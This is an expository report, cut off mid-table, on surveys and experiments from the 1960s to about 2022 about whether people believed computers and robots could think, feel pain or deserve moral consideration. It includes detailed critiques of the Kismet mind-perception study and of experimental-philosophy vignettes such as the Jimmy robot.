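# Public attitudes toward machine experience and moral patiency before large language model chatbots

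## What did the early surveys ask, and about which machines?

Public attitudes toward machine experience are people's beliefs about whether computers and robots can feel. These beliefs are closely tied to beliefs about moral patiency, the status of a being that others can wrong. Psychologists, philosophers, robotics researchers and pollsters had studied both for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a conversational program built on a large language model, which is trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text of its own. The people who answered the earlier surveys had in mind other machines, such as room-sized computers, robot pets, robot vacuum cleaners and characters in films. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that most of the psychological research predates the recent advances in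 AI, so it is unclear how much of it applies to chatbots.

### Robert Lee and the "thinking machine"

In May 1963 interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes to technology at IBM, published the results in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. He had published a plainer account in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966. Few Americans had seen a computer firsthand. They knew about computers from newspapers and television, including election broadcasts, and called them "amazing", "fantastic" and "astounding".

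Lee found two attitudes toward computers. Most people regarded the computer as a useful tool for business, science and the space programme. There was also an underlying unease about a machine that thinks for itself, a kind of superbrain that instantly solves problems no ordinary person could follow. The two attitudes were independent, so the same person could hold both. Harrington (1986), in a thesis on computer anxiety, gives Lee's names for them, the "Beneficial Tool of Man Perspective" and the "Awesome Thinking Machine Perspective", and notes that Lee did not think the second was wholly negative. One statement typical of the second was "There is no limit to what these machines can do", which a person might say with dread or admiration.

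Lee attributed the unease less to job losses than to the idea that a machine might do what people had thought only a human mind could do. He compared this blow to human standing to those dealt by Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone worried about the machine.

Lee's questionnaire gave respondents little chance to say whether they thought machines could feel. Agnir (1989), in *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges*, reprints 17 of its statements. One reads "They can think like a human being thinks". Others say that the machines can seem smarter than people, that they make important decisions better than people do, and that they may one day run our lives. None mentions feeling, pain or rights. Three statements may be missing, since Agnir elsewhere calls the list a "20-point questionnaire". The missing ones are probably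 three that appear in a later Australian study, about the fascination of "electronic brain machines", their serious mistakes and their use for evil purposes. These don't mention feeling either. Agnir also reprints four other computer questionnaires of the period, of which two ask whether computers can think and none asks whether they can feel.

The sample size and the use of personal interviews make this better evidence than many later studies offer. But Lee reported his findings in 1966 "in simple qualitative terms", so readers cannot tell how many people believed that computers think. The wording of the items also favored the idea they were meant to measure. "Electronic brain" was a common phrase at the time. *Computers*, a popular American book of 1962, introduces its subject with talk of electronic "brains" and "thinking machines". Respondents who had just heard the machine called a brain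 may have found it easier to agree that it thinks.

Lee thought the unease would fade as people had more contact with computers. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who had indirect contact with computers, through their work or acquaintances, were less likely to feel uneasy than those who had none. He cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied some 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and found that they showed little tendency to attribute human characteristics to the machine. Both findings are correlations, and people at ease with computers may have been more likely to end up near one.

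Later researchers reused Lee's statements. Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986) reported on 271 sets of answers from users of an Australian university library. The questionnaire included some of Lee's items and the statement "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter". On average, the library users disagreed with that statement. The researchers also used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions in many correlated ratings. It grouped the statement about minds with complaints that computers refuse to trust their users and act as if they always know best, so having a mind here meant little more than being obstinate.

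### Four questions and the words for them

A person could agree that a computer thinks like a human because it does sums, or because it seems to have an inner life, and Lee's item cannot tell the two apart. Later surveys did ask about feeling. They often ran together four questions that have different answers:

- Does this machine feel?
- Could any machine ever feel?
- Would it be wrong to harm it?
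- Should it have rights?

Someone may be sure that no machine feels today and still expect that one will. They may also think it wrong to kick a robot dog that feels nothing, because a child loves it or because the habit of kicking spreads to real dogs. Something can also have rights without having feelings. Dreksler and colleagues note that the law already extends some rights and protections to corporations and to parts of the natural environment, which hardly anyone thinks have experiences.

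*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2021 AIMS survey, which asked separately whether any existing machine is sentient, whether one ever could be, and whether sentient machines deserve respect or legal rights. The questions about respect and rights are conditional on a machine being sentient. A respondent who thinks no machine will ever feel anything can consistently agree that a sentient one should have rights, so high support does not show how many people expect sentient machines to exist.

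Mind perception is the judgement that another being has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Psychologists commonly divide these capacities into experience and agency, following a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, hunger, fear or joy, and agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself.

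A warehouse robot might work out the shortest route to a shelf, remember which aisle was blocked yesterday and wait for people to pass. An onlooker may readily say that it plans and remembers, but deny that it minds being stuck. She credits the robot with agency but not with experience. If she also believes that only beings with feelings can be wronged, she does not see the robot as a moral patient, however well it plans. She might still blame it for running over someone's foot, which would mean treating it as a moral agent, a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible.

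Two further terms come from philosophy. A being has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that being. Dreksler and colleagues explained it in their questionnaire as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". Sentience is narrower and means the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. If there were something it is like for the warehouse robot to see a red shelf, but nothing ever pleased or hurt it, the robot would have subjective experience but not sentience.

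Survey writers have not kept to these distinctions. Anthis and colleagues observe that some people use "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably, and that "consciousness" has many meanings. Polls about conscious robots and sentient robots may therefore get different answers from people who differ only in how they use the words. Philosophers also dispute what makes a being a moral patient. Subjective experience is among the criteria they propose most often, but some have proposed agency or life instead. A respondent who shares such a view could think a machine can be wronged without thinking that it feels.

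### Which machine did people picture?

The machines people were asked about changed as much as the wording of the questions. Lee's respondents pictured a mainframe, a computer that filled a room and belonged to a company, a university or the armed forces. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), a poll by the magazine Creative Computing, still found that 25% of adults and 31% of young people thought computers were beyond the understanding of the typical person. Small computers reached homes and offices within the next decade, and Agnir recalls that *Time* magazine named the computer its Man of the Year for 1982. Machines with faces, bodies and voices came later.

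| Date | Machine | What people could observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Mainframe computers | Cabinets and printouts, mostly in the news |
| 1968 and 1977 | Film characters: HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, C-3PO and R2-D2 in *Star Wars* | Machines that plead, fret and show loyalty |
| Late 1990s | Kismet, a robot head from MIT | Eyes, ears, eyebrows and lips that formed expressions; babble without words |
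| 1999 | AIBO, Sony's robot dog | Walking, chasing a ball, reacting to touch |
| 2000 | ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot | Walking on two legs, climbing stairs |
| 2002 | Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner | Crossing a floor and turning away from obstacles |
| 2011 | Siri, Apple's voice assistant on the iPhone | Short spoken answers to requests |
| 2014 | Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant for the home | Short spoken answers from a loudspeaker |

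People have reason to judge these machines very differently. Kismet had a face that could look sad, but it could not speak a sentence. A Roomba has no face, but its owner sees it every day and may free it when it gets stuck under the sofa. Siri and Alexa speak but have no body to hurt, and people mostly use such assistants through set routines and commands, as Anthis and colleagues remark of Alexa. Before 2022, the only machines most people had watched hold a long, free conversation were film characters, and screenwriters had already decided whether those characters had feelings.

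When a questionnaire says only "robot", it is hard to tell which machine each respondent was judging. One person may have C-3PO in mind and another a factory arm. Researchers who named or showed a particular machine avoided this problem, but their results may not apply to other robots. The 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, for example, used Kismet, and people may judge a robot without a face differently. Most respondents probably knew Kismet only from a picture and a few lines of description.

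### Who asked, and how

Four groups of researchers did most of this work, with different aims. Opinion pollsters wanted to know how many people held a view. They asked the same fixed questions of a representative sample, recruited or weighted to match a population on traits such as age, sex and education, and reported the share who agreed.

Psychologists of mind perception wanted to know how people judge minds in general, so they asked about robots alongside babies, animals and adults. They usually had respondents rate, on a numerical scale, how far each being could feel pain or make plans. Some used paired comparisons, in which respondents said which of two beings had more of a capacity. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the experimenters chose the capacities in advance. A respondent who rated a robot's fear at two out of seven might never have considered whether robots feel fear.

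Experimental philosophers test whether ordinary people apply concepts such as pain or consciousness the way philosophers assume they do. They rely on vignettes, short written scenarios that respondents read and then answer questions about. Researchers can change one detail, such as whether a robot or a human smells a flower, and keep the rest of the story the same. Like the psychologists, experimental philosophers have often used convenience samples, which are made up of people who are easy to reach, such as students or paid online workers.

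Researchers in human-robot interaction observe how people behave with machines, such as what they do when told to switch a robot off or strike it. This avoids the problems of wording, but behaviour is also hard to interpret. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues showed that people apply social habits to computers. Anthis and colleagues, summarising that work, stress that people can respond this way without believing that the computer has human characteristics. A person who hesitates to hurt a robot may therefore be following a habit of etiquette, and has not necessarily concluded that the robot suffers.

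### Why the line falls at November 2022

Until 2022, the idea that a language model might feel something interested mainly specialists. Early that year Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". In June Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. Google fired him, and the dispute became the first large public debate about a language model's sentience. According to Dreksler and colleagues, some commentators called the claim premature, while others thought it a distraction from more pressing risks of AI.

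Hardly anyone who followed that debate could talk to LaMDA. They relied on transcripts and Lemoine's account, much as Lee's respondents had relied on newspapers to judge the mainframe. Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, which became the fastest-growing app in the world, according to Anthis and colleagues. Survey respondents could now answer questions about "AI" from their own conversations. Questionnaires changed as well. The 2021 AIMS questionnaire had left out GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for fear that the name would soon mean little to respondents. A supplementary survey in 2023 asked, "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?"

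The boundary separates people who could hardly have held a long conversation with a capable language model from people who might have done so recently, and this difference is the most likely to affect how they judge whether a machine feels. The separation is imperfect because anyone who answered a survey between June and November 2022 may have read about Lemoine, and a minority had used earlier chatbots.

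This report dates surveys by when people answered, which can be years before publication. Lee's interviews took place seven years before his 1970 report. The first AIMS respondents answered in November and December 2021, so their answers belong to the early period even though Anthis and colleagues published in 2024. A respondent who rated a photograph of Kismet in 2023 falls outside that period, although the machine is old, because ChatGPT was already in the news.

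## Which mental capacities did people think a robot had?

People who judged robots' minds before 2022 usually credited them with some ability to remember, plan, communicate and perceive, and with little or no ability to feel hunger, pain or fear. The best-known evidence comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), an online survey published in *Science*. Its division of the mind into experience and agency shaped much of the later work on robots. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012) argues that some humanlike machines unsettle people because they seem to have experience, rather than because they seem to have agency.

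### The Harvard survey

Visitors to the survey's website chose one of 24 short questionnaires. Eighteen covered one mental capacity each, such as pain, memory or self-control. The other six covered personal judgements, such as which of two characters the respondent liked more.

All 24 questionnaires used the same 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a woman who had recently died, a frog, a pet dog, a chimpanzee, God, and the robot head Kismet.

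Each respondent compared 13 characters in all 78 possible pairs, answering the same question about each pair. Someone who had chosen the pain questionnaire might see Kismet beside the frog and mark which was more capable of physical or emotional pain. The five-point scale had "Both equally" in the middle and "Much more this one" at either end.

Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed questionnaires, about 100 for each question, from 2,040 people. Respondents had followed links from other research groups and from lists of online psychology studies. Their average age was 30, 64% were female, 78% were white and 70% were Christian. This was a convenience sample, so it cannot show what share of any country's population held a given view.

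People in the survey said only whether Kismet could feel more or less pain than something else, not how much it could feel. Pain and memory were on separate questionnaires, and most people filled in only one, so few judged Kismet on both.

### How 18 capacities became two factors

The researchers averaged everyone's answers to each questionnaire, which gave each of the 13 characters one score for each of the 18 capacities. The frog, for example, had one score for hunger and another for planning.

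Some capacities rose and fell together from one character to the next. Characters that scored high on hunger also scored high on pain, and the published figures imply a correlation of about .92. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern.) Hunger and self-control were less closely related, with a correlation of about .32. For example, respondents saw the baby as capable of hunger but with little self-control, and God as the opposite.

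They used a form of factor analysis called principal components analysis. Two underlying scores, or factors, accounted for 96% of the variation. Each capacity has a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the capacity and the factor. These are 12 of the 18:

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
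| Pleasure | .85 | .51 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Communication | .66 | .74 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Squaring a capacity's loading on a factor gives the share of the capacity's variation that the factor accounts for. One factor accounts for 94% of the variation in hunger and the other for 2%, and the figures for self-control are nearly reversed. The two factors account for almost equal shares of the variation in consciousness, 50% and 48%.

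The researchers had to name the factors themselves, because the calculation does not supply names. They called the factor dominated by hunger, fear and pain "experience", and the one dominated by self-control, morality and memory "agency". Another reader of the table might have called them "body" and "character".

### Kismet's position

Kismet scored near the bottom on experience and between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency. The baby scored high on experience but low on agency. Adults scored high on both, and the dead woman scored low on both.

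Gray and colleagues adjusted their experience scores to run from 0 to 1, so 0 marks the lowest place among these 13 characters and need not mean no feeling at all. A respondent who thought that the robot, Kismet, felt a little, though less than a frog, could have given much the same answers as one who thought it felt nothing. A post on the economics site Econlib therefore goes too far when it reads the robot's score as "virtually at 0" and infers that most people do not think it is conscious at all.

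The agency score also needs careful interpretation because of how Kismet was described to respondents. They were told that it belonged to a new class of "sociable" robots, that it perceives social signals by sight and sound, and that it returns "his own signals" (with the masculine pronoun) through gaze, expression, posture and babble. One of the agency capacities was communication, which the questionnaire defined as conveying thoughts or feelings to others, and respondents had more or less been told that Kismet could do this.

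Respondents compared the robot with a chimpanzee, Toby, after reading about the robot's social skills but nothing about the chimpanzee's abilities. They were told that Toby was two years old and lived at an outdoor laboratory in Uganda.

Respondents' backgrounds made some difference. Of 234 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or the more and less religious, 23 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance alone. Republicans credited the robot with less agency than Democrats did, but they also credited the chimpanzee, the girl and the woman with less.

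### Experience, agency and harm

For one of the six personal judgements, respondents chose which of two characters it would be more painful for them to harm if they had to harm one. Across the 13 characters, reluctance to harm correlated at .85 with experience and .26 with agency. In Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray concluded more generally from results like these that people give moral worth to beings they think can feel and hold responsible those they think have agency.

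This is the usual evidence that people tie moral patiency to experience, but it is weaker than its influence suggests. The question was about how painful the act would be for the respondent. People may find it very painful to harm a baby or a pet they love, whatever they think about its rights. There were also only 13 characters. If they were a random sample, the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from .56 to .95 for experience and from −.34 to .71 for agency.

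Only one of the 13 characters, the robot Kismet, was a machine. People were, unsurprisingly, more reluctant to harm a baby than a frog or a robot, and perceived experience matched this order more closely than perceived agency did. These correlations therefore cannot show whether people would become more reluctant to harm Kismet if they came to believe that it felt pain. Testing that would take an experiment in which the same robot appears to feel more to some people than to others.

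### One dimension, two or three?

There are three alternatives to dividing mental capacities into experience and agency. One is a single dimension, on which beings simply have more or less mind, and the oldest evidence for it is in the Harvard data. Principal components analysis first finds the single score that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The size of that score, its eigenvalue, was 15.85 out of a total of 18 (1 for each capacity), so it accounted for 88% of the variation. The next score accounted for 8%. On those figures, a researcher could reasonably have stopped at one dimension.

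Gray and colleagues kept two factors and then rotated them, which makes the results easier to describe without changing the data. Rotation keeps the total variance the factors explain the same but divides it differently between them. After rotation, the squared loadings sum to about 48% of the variance for experience and 48% for agency.

The 88% belongs to a general dimension that runs midway between experience and agency. Before rotation, every capacity has a loading of at least .79 on it. Hunger has the lowest, at .79, while self-control has .81 and consciousness .99. Readers have often confused the two stages of the analysis. The Econlib post, for example, credits experience with the whole 88% and calls agency a remote second.

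In this survey, the characters' consciousness scores were almost equivalent to their overall amount of mind. Kismet's low experience score therefore doesn't by itself prove that people thought robots were unconscious, because its middling agency score is about as relevant.

In the survey, a character could rate high on one dimension and low on the other, as the baby and God did. The Harvard Gazette calls the two dimensions independent, but the researchers used varimax rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles and so makes the factors uncorrelated whatever the data look like. Much of the case for a second dimension rests on characters like the baby and God, and with only 13 characters in all, swapping two or three could change the result noticeably.

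Psychologists who surveyed students in Sydney took the one-dimensional reading furthest. They published in 2022 but collected the students' answers before 2017. Across four studies, 270 students each rated at least 40 entities on six to nine capacities. The entities included people of different ages, animals, institutions, forces of nature, a chair and a rock. One dimension, running from the rock to the adult human, explained between 80% and 85% of the variation. The result held whether students rated one entity at a time on every capacity or one capacity at a time for every entity.

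That share is slightly smaller than the 88% in the Harvard data, so the disagreement is partly about whether the remaining variance should count as a separate dimension. The choice of entities also favours a single dimension, because any two capacities will rise together across a list that runs from rocks and chairs, which have none of the capacities, to adult humans, who have them all. With as few as six capacities, finer divisions are unlikely to appear. Three of the four studies included no emotions such as fear or joy.

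#### Judging many capacities at once

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) made a different objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. Each Harvard respondent compared many beings on one capacity, which shows how people rank beings but not which capacities they think belong together. The researchers therefore had each person rate a single being on 40 capacities, from 0 ("Not at all capable") to 6 ("Highly capable").

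The researchers recruited American online workers in December 2015 and January 2016. In the first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot, each shown in a photograph with no description. The researchers picked these two because people disagree about them. If people who say a robot can feel joy also tend to say it can feel pride, that suggests people connect joy with pride. A second study with 406 people repeated the first, and a third showed the beetle and robot side by side. In a fourth, 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

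All four studies produced three factors, which the researchers called body, heart and mind:

- **Body** included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, along with free will.
- **Heart** included pride, guilt and embarrassment, along with telling right from wrong.
- **Mind** included seeing, hearing and remembering, along with working toward a goal.

Each factor mixes what the Harvard group would call experience with what it would call agency.

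The older description of robots as having much agency and little experience does not fit these studies well. People readily agreed that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, which would ordinarily count as kinds of experience. They mostly denied that it had free will or could tell right from wrong, though morality was among the strongest agency items in 2007. The Harvard questionnaires had included no questions about sight, hearing or touch, so they could not have detected the one kind of experience that people grant to robots.

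Weisman and colleagues also checked whether their longer list had caused the difference. They had 248 people repeat the Harvard procedure and another 549 make the same paired comparisons with the new list of 40 capacities. Both groups' answers produced two dimensions resembling experience and agency. Since changing the list did not change the number of dimensions, that number depends largely on the task people do.

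The three-factor result also has a weakness. The first three studies pooled the answers about beetles and robots, so part of the "body" factor is the difference between an animal and a machine. "Doing computations" had a loading of −.73 on this factor in the first study, presumably because robots compute and beetles do not. The loading weakened to −.40 in the fourth study, which used 21 entities. When the researchers analysed the beetle and the robot separately, as they had originally planned, the most reliable division was between emotions and perception.

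#### Malle's three dimensions

Malle (*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, 2019) also found three dimensions, with somewhat different contents. Affect covers bodily feelings and emotions. Moral and mental regulation includes having values, planning and understanding other people's thoughts. Reality interaction covers perceiving, learning, remembering and communicating.

Malle calls robots a projection screen for people's ideas about minds, since nobody knows what kind of mind they have. In Malle's first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including "the most advanced robot in 2050". In the second, 415 online workers judged an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities. In the last, 304 people judged an adult, a two-year-old, a home robot or a military robot. To decide how many dimensions to keep, Malle relied mainly on a test that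 compares the real data with randomly shuffled data and discards any dimension that chance could have produced. This left three dimensions each time.

On this account, the Harvard group's agency dimension combined two separate kinds of capacity. Malle points out that its strongest items mixed planning and self-control with memory, morality and emotion recognition. For example, people can accept that a robot vacuum cleaner interacts with reality when it maps a room without thinking that it has values.

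When Malle asked people which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, their answers followed a different pattern. Five dimensions fitted best, with affect split into negative states such as anger and pain, and positive ones such as gratitude and friendship. Someone may well want a household robot capable of friendship but not rage, even if they think a being with one emotion would normally have the others.

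The four designs differ in almost every respect:

| Researchers | What each person judged | Capacities | Entities | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | All pairs of entities, on one capacity | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues | One or two entities, on all capacities | 40 | 2 or 21 | 3 |
| Malle | One entity, on all capacities | 28 to 54 | 4 or 16 | 3 |
| The Sydney team | All entities, on all capacities | 6 to 9 | 40 or 43 | 1 |

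Two dimensions seem to describe fairly well how people rank different beings. Three dimensions better describe what people think about a particular robot, because they separate seeing a red light from knowing that it is wrong to drive through it. The number of dimensions matters in practice because, if people judged minds on a single scale, a machine that seemed cleverer would also seem more able to suffer. With two or three dimensions, it might not.

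These studies do not settle which factor consciousness belongs to. In 2007 it fell midway between experience and agency. When Weisman's group repeated the Harvard procedure, it leaned toward experience (loadings of .68 on experience and .51 on agency), but when they used the same procedure with 40 capacities, it leaned toward agency (.61 on agency and .42 on experience). When people rated a single being, consciousness grouped with bodily capacities such as hunger and pain. Malle left it out, along with personality and embarrassment, because it had failed to distinguish the factors. This may be partly because the word has many meanings.

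### Robots in general

In a 2008 study, Nick Haslam and colleagues examined how people in Australia, China and Italy thought humans differ from animals, robots and supernatural beings. In all three countries, people said that robots chiefly lack emotions and desires, so the evidence that people deny feelings to robots is not limited to Kismet or to Americans. They thought that animals lack higher thought and refined emotions but perceive the world better than humans do, and that supernatural beings surpass humans in both thought and perception.

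Haslam was studying dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to other people. His theory distinguishes qualities that set humans apart from animals, such as refined thought, from qualities that set them apart from machines, such as warmth and emotion. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* notes that this pair closely resembles agency and experience. The two groups had different aims and used different methods. Malle describes Haslam's analysis as mapping kinds of mental state by how similarly people judged them. One axis separated perception from everything else, and the other separated thoughts and intentions from desires and emotions.

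These answers were also comparisons, so they show that people thought robots had less emotion than humans, but not whether they thought robots had any. Respondents were judging robots as a category, and each may have pictured a different machine.

A later preprint, *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, addresses that problem by using 251 robots from a database of robot pictures. About 300 raters again saw more agency than experience in them. Kismet was thus typical in being rated higher on agency than on experience, although a picture shows a robot's appearance and not what it can do. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 26 entities and also put machines low on experience. Even the AI rated highest on experience, a robot dog, scored far below an ant.

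### Above a chimpanzee or below a frog?

How much agency people saw in robots is less clear. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), Oliver Jacobs, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reports eleven experiments from 2020 to 2024 and concludes that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI. In a survey published in 2022, he and two colleagues had people rate 24 characters, including humans, animals, inanimate objects, fictional robots and eight real machines.

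Robots as a group scored below humans on both agency and experience. Their scores also varied considerably, even with the fictional robots excluded. The researchers concluded that people were more willing to attribute some mind to robots than earlier work had suggested. Yet all eight real robots scored below a frog on agency, whereas Kismet had scored above a chimpanzee in an earlier survey. Several differences between the surveys could explain this discrepancy.

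The robot's description may have influenced which capacities people thought it had. The Harvard respondents in 2007 read that Kismet picks up social signals and replies to them, and they probably took this as information about what it could do. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) used three experiments to test whether the way a researcher introduces a robot, and the way it behaves, affect the mind people see in it. Both made a difference in virtual settings but not when people met the robot in person. The Harvard respondents saw a photograph on a screen, the kind of setting where an introduction matters.

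Weisman and colleagues repeated the Harvard survey with the descriptions shortened to a few words, such as "green frog". The two dimensions reappeared, so the long descriptions had not created them. The published tables give the loadings of the capacities but not the positions of the characters, so they do not show where Kismet fell on those dimensions.

The machines also differed. Kismet had an expressive face and was the only machine among the 13 characters, so respondents had no more capable machine to compare it with. The 2022 survey included fictional robots alongside real machines. Film robots often talk, scheme and make friends, so real machines may seem like appliances by comparison.

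The meaning of "agency" also differed. In 2007 it was mostly self-control, morality, memory and planning, and a frog compares poorly on all of these. Jacobs describes agency as the ability to do things. A frog jumps, hunts and flees without being told to, while most machines wait for a command. The people in Weisman's studies made a similar distinction when they denied robots free will and grouped it with the living body. People could therefore credit a robot with a better memory than a frog and still see it as less of an agent.

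The scales may matter just as much. Someone who thinks a machine has no agency can give it the lowest mark on an absolute scale, but not in a paired comparison. Suppose a respondent thinks Kismet has a trace of memory and the frog has slightly less. On an absolute scale, both would get a low mark, and a small change of mood could reverse their order. In the Harvard survey, which used paired comparisons, the respondent would rank Kismet above the frog every time. Jacobs's thesis contains some evidence that the format matters, although it concerns art. People favoured human-made over AI-made pictures more strongly when they had to choose between them than when they gave each a number.

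Kismet's agency score came from the factor analysis, which adjusts for experience, rather than from an average of its scores for memory, planning and so on. Thought, for example, has loadings of .68 on experience and .73 on agency. A robot 1.5 standard deviations below the average character in experience and 0.3 above it in agency would have an expected thought score of (.68 × −1.5) + (.73 × 0.3), or about 0.8 standard deviations below average. A robot can thus have above-average agency on the chart even though people rank it well below average at thinking. Plain ratings include no such adjustment, so the same opinions would put the robot lower.

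How agency was defined and scored probably explains more of the gap than any change in opinion between 2007 and 2022. Both would have raised Kismet relative to animals, whatever people thought of it. A direct test would give people Kismet's original description and have them rate Kismet and the frog separately on each capacity.

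## Did people think a robot could feel pain or be conscious?

In experiments before 2022, most people denied that a simple robot could feel pain but were willing to say that it could see colours. It is harder to establish whether they thought a robot could be conscious, because philosophers disagree about whether non-philosophers have the concept of subjective experience, and people who lack that concept can't have an opinion about which machines have such experience. The evidence comes mainly from vignettes used by experimental philosophers.

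### Companies that intend but do not feel

In the first of these experiments, published in 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had people rate sentences about a company's mental states from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, gives an average of 6.3 for "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" and 3.7 for a sentence about the company experiencing great joy.

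Knobe and Prinz concluded that people judge whether something has beliefs and intentions by what it does, but also consider what it is made of when judging whether it has feelings. If they are right, people would attribute beliefs but not feelings to a company, which makes plans and responds to setbacks much as a person does but has no body or brain of its own. They would also attribute beliefs but not pain to a robot that behaved exactly like a person.

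In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe wrote that people "balked" at all the sentences about feelings. That overstates the result, since 3.7 is just below the middle of the scale. One such sentence, about the company experiencing a sudden urge to advertise on the internet, got ratings high enough to surprise Knobe and Prinz. When they retested it, it averaged 2.9 with the word "experiencing" and 3.9 with "feeling", the opposite of what we would expect if the word "feeling" put people off.

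Another comparison was flawed because its two sentences differed in two ways. "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1 and "Acme Corporation feels regret" only 2.8, but the second sentence both adds "feels" and leaves out what the regret is about. In 2010, Adam Arico tested these changes separately. He had people rate sentences saying that McDonald's was upset or was feeling upset, with and without the words "about the court's ruling". Mentioning the ruling made a large difference to the ratings, but adding "feeling" made none. Much of the earlier gap therefore probably arose because the second sentence didn't say what the company regretted. People still found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call a man named Donald upset, mainly when the sentence gave no reason.

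Companies are also an awkward test case. Sytsma and Machery objected that companies differ from people in how they behave as well as in what they are made of. For example, a company can hire someone but cannot go for a walk. Other critics suggested that people who say a company is upset may mean its staff. A robot avoids both problems because it is a single thing and a story can describe it as behaving just like a person.

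### Human and robot bodies, human and computer brains

In a paper published in 2010, Bryce Huebner had 95 people each read about one of four characters, which had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the character had a certain belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and that it felt pain. In a second experiment, he asked 109 people about emotion instead of pain. The statements included "It believes that triangles have three sides" and "It feels happy when it gets what it wants".

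Ratings for belief did not differ significantly among the four characters, but ratings for pain did. People were more willing to ascribe pain to the ordinary human than to any of the other three, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Either a robot body or a computer brain was therefore enough to make people less willing to ascribe pain.

People were hesitant about attributing feelings to robots rather than firmly opposed to it. Of the 25 people who read about a human body with a computer brain, 11 agreed that the character felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For the robot body with a human brain, the figures were 9, 7 and 7. Knobe's article for Scientific American describes people as "not willing" to say that a robot feels happy, but the data do not support a claim that strong. In the second experiment, the responses of the 28 people who judged the robot with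 a processor did not differ significantly from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither.

Huebner took the results to mean that ordinary people will ascribe beliefs to anything organised in the right way but are more demanding about pain and emotion. If so, the type of character should affect ratings of feelings more than ratings of beliefs, but neither experiment found a statistically significant difference of this kind (p = .13 in the first and .16 in the second). With fewer than 30 people per character, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference.

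Later researchers made the robot more lifelike. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, described robot babies built of silicon and steel to train teenagers in childcare. The robots cried when someone pinched them, and nobody could tell them from newborns, even after a full day of caring for one. *On the Matter of Robot Minds* reports that respondents were also reluctant to attribute pain to robots.

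A robot's materials may be only part of the reason people doubted it could feel pain. In 2021 Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater asked people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and built an exact physical duplicate, including the brain. Agreement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured averaged only 4.25 on a seven-point scale. People were therefore unsure about an artificial being's pain even when it was made of flesh. Some of them may have doubted that the copying would work. Asking whether the duplicate would also have the original's scars would have helped to rule that out, but the questionnaire had no such question.

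### Jimmy, who saw red but felt no pain

The most debated of these experiments compared a robot called Jimmy with a student called Timmy. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009, published in a journal in 2010), Sytsma and Machery challenged the assumption that philosophers and ordinary people think of subjective experience in the same way. Jimmy was a simple machine with wheels, a video camera and two grasping arms. In its picture, it resembled Shakey, a robot built in California in the late 1960s.

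In one story, Jimmy or Timmy completed the task of finding a red box among boxes of other colours and putting it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gave an electric shock, and Jimmy or Timmy did not try to move it again. Respondents answered either "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale from 1 ("Clearly no") through 4 ("Not sure") to 7 ("Clearly yes").

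The respondents were visitors to a website for studies of this kind. The analysis covered 372 people with philosophical training, meaning at least an undergraduate major in progress, and 231 without it. It left out people who had misread the story, such as those who took "see red" to mean "get angry". Between 52 and 100 people are behind each average:

| Question | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
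|---|---|---|
| Did Timmy see red? | 5.90 | 5.98 |
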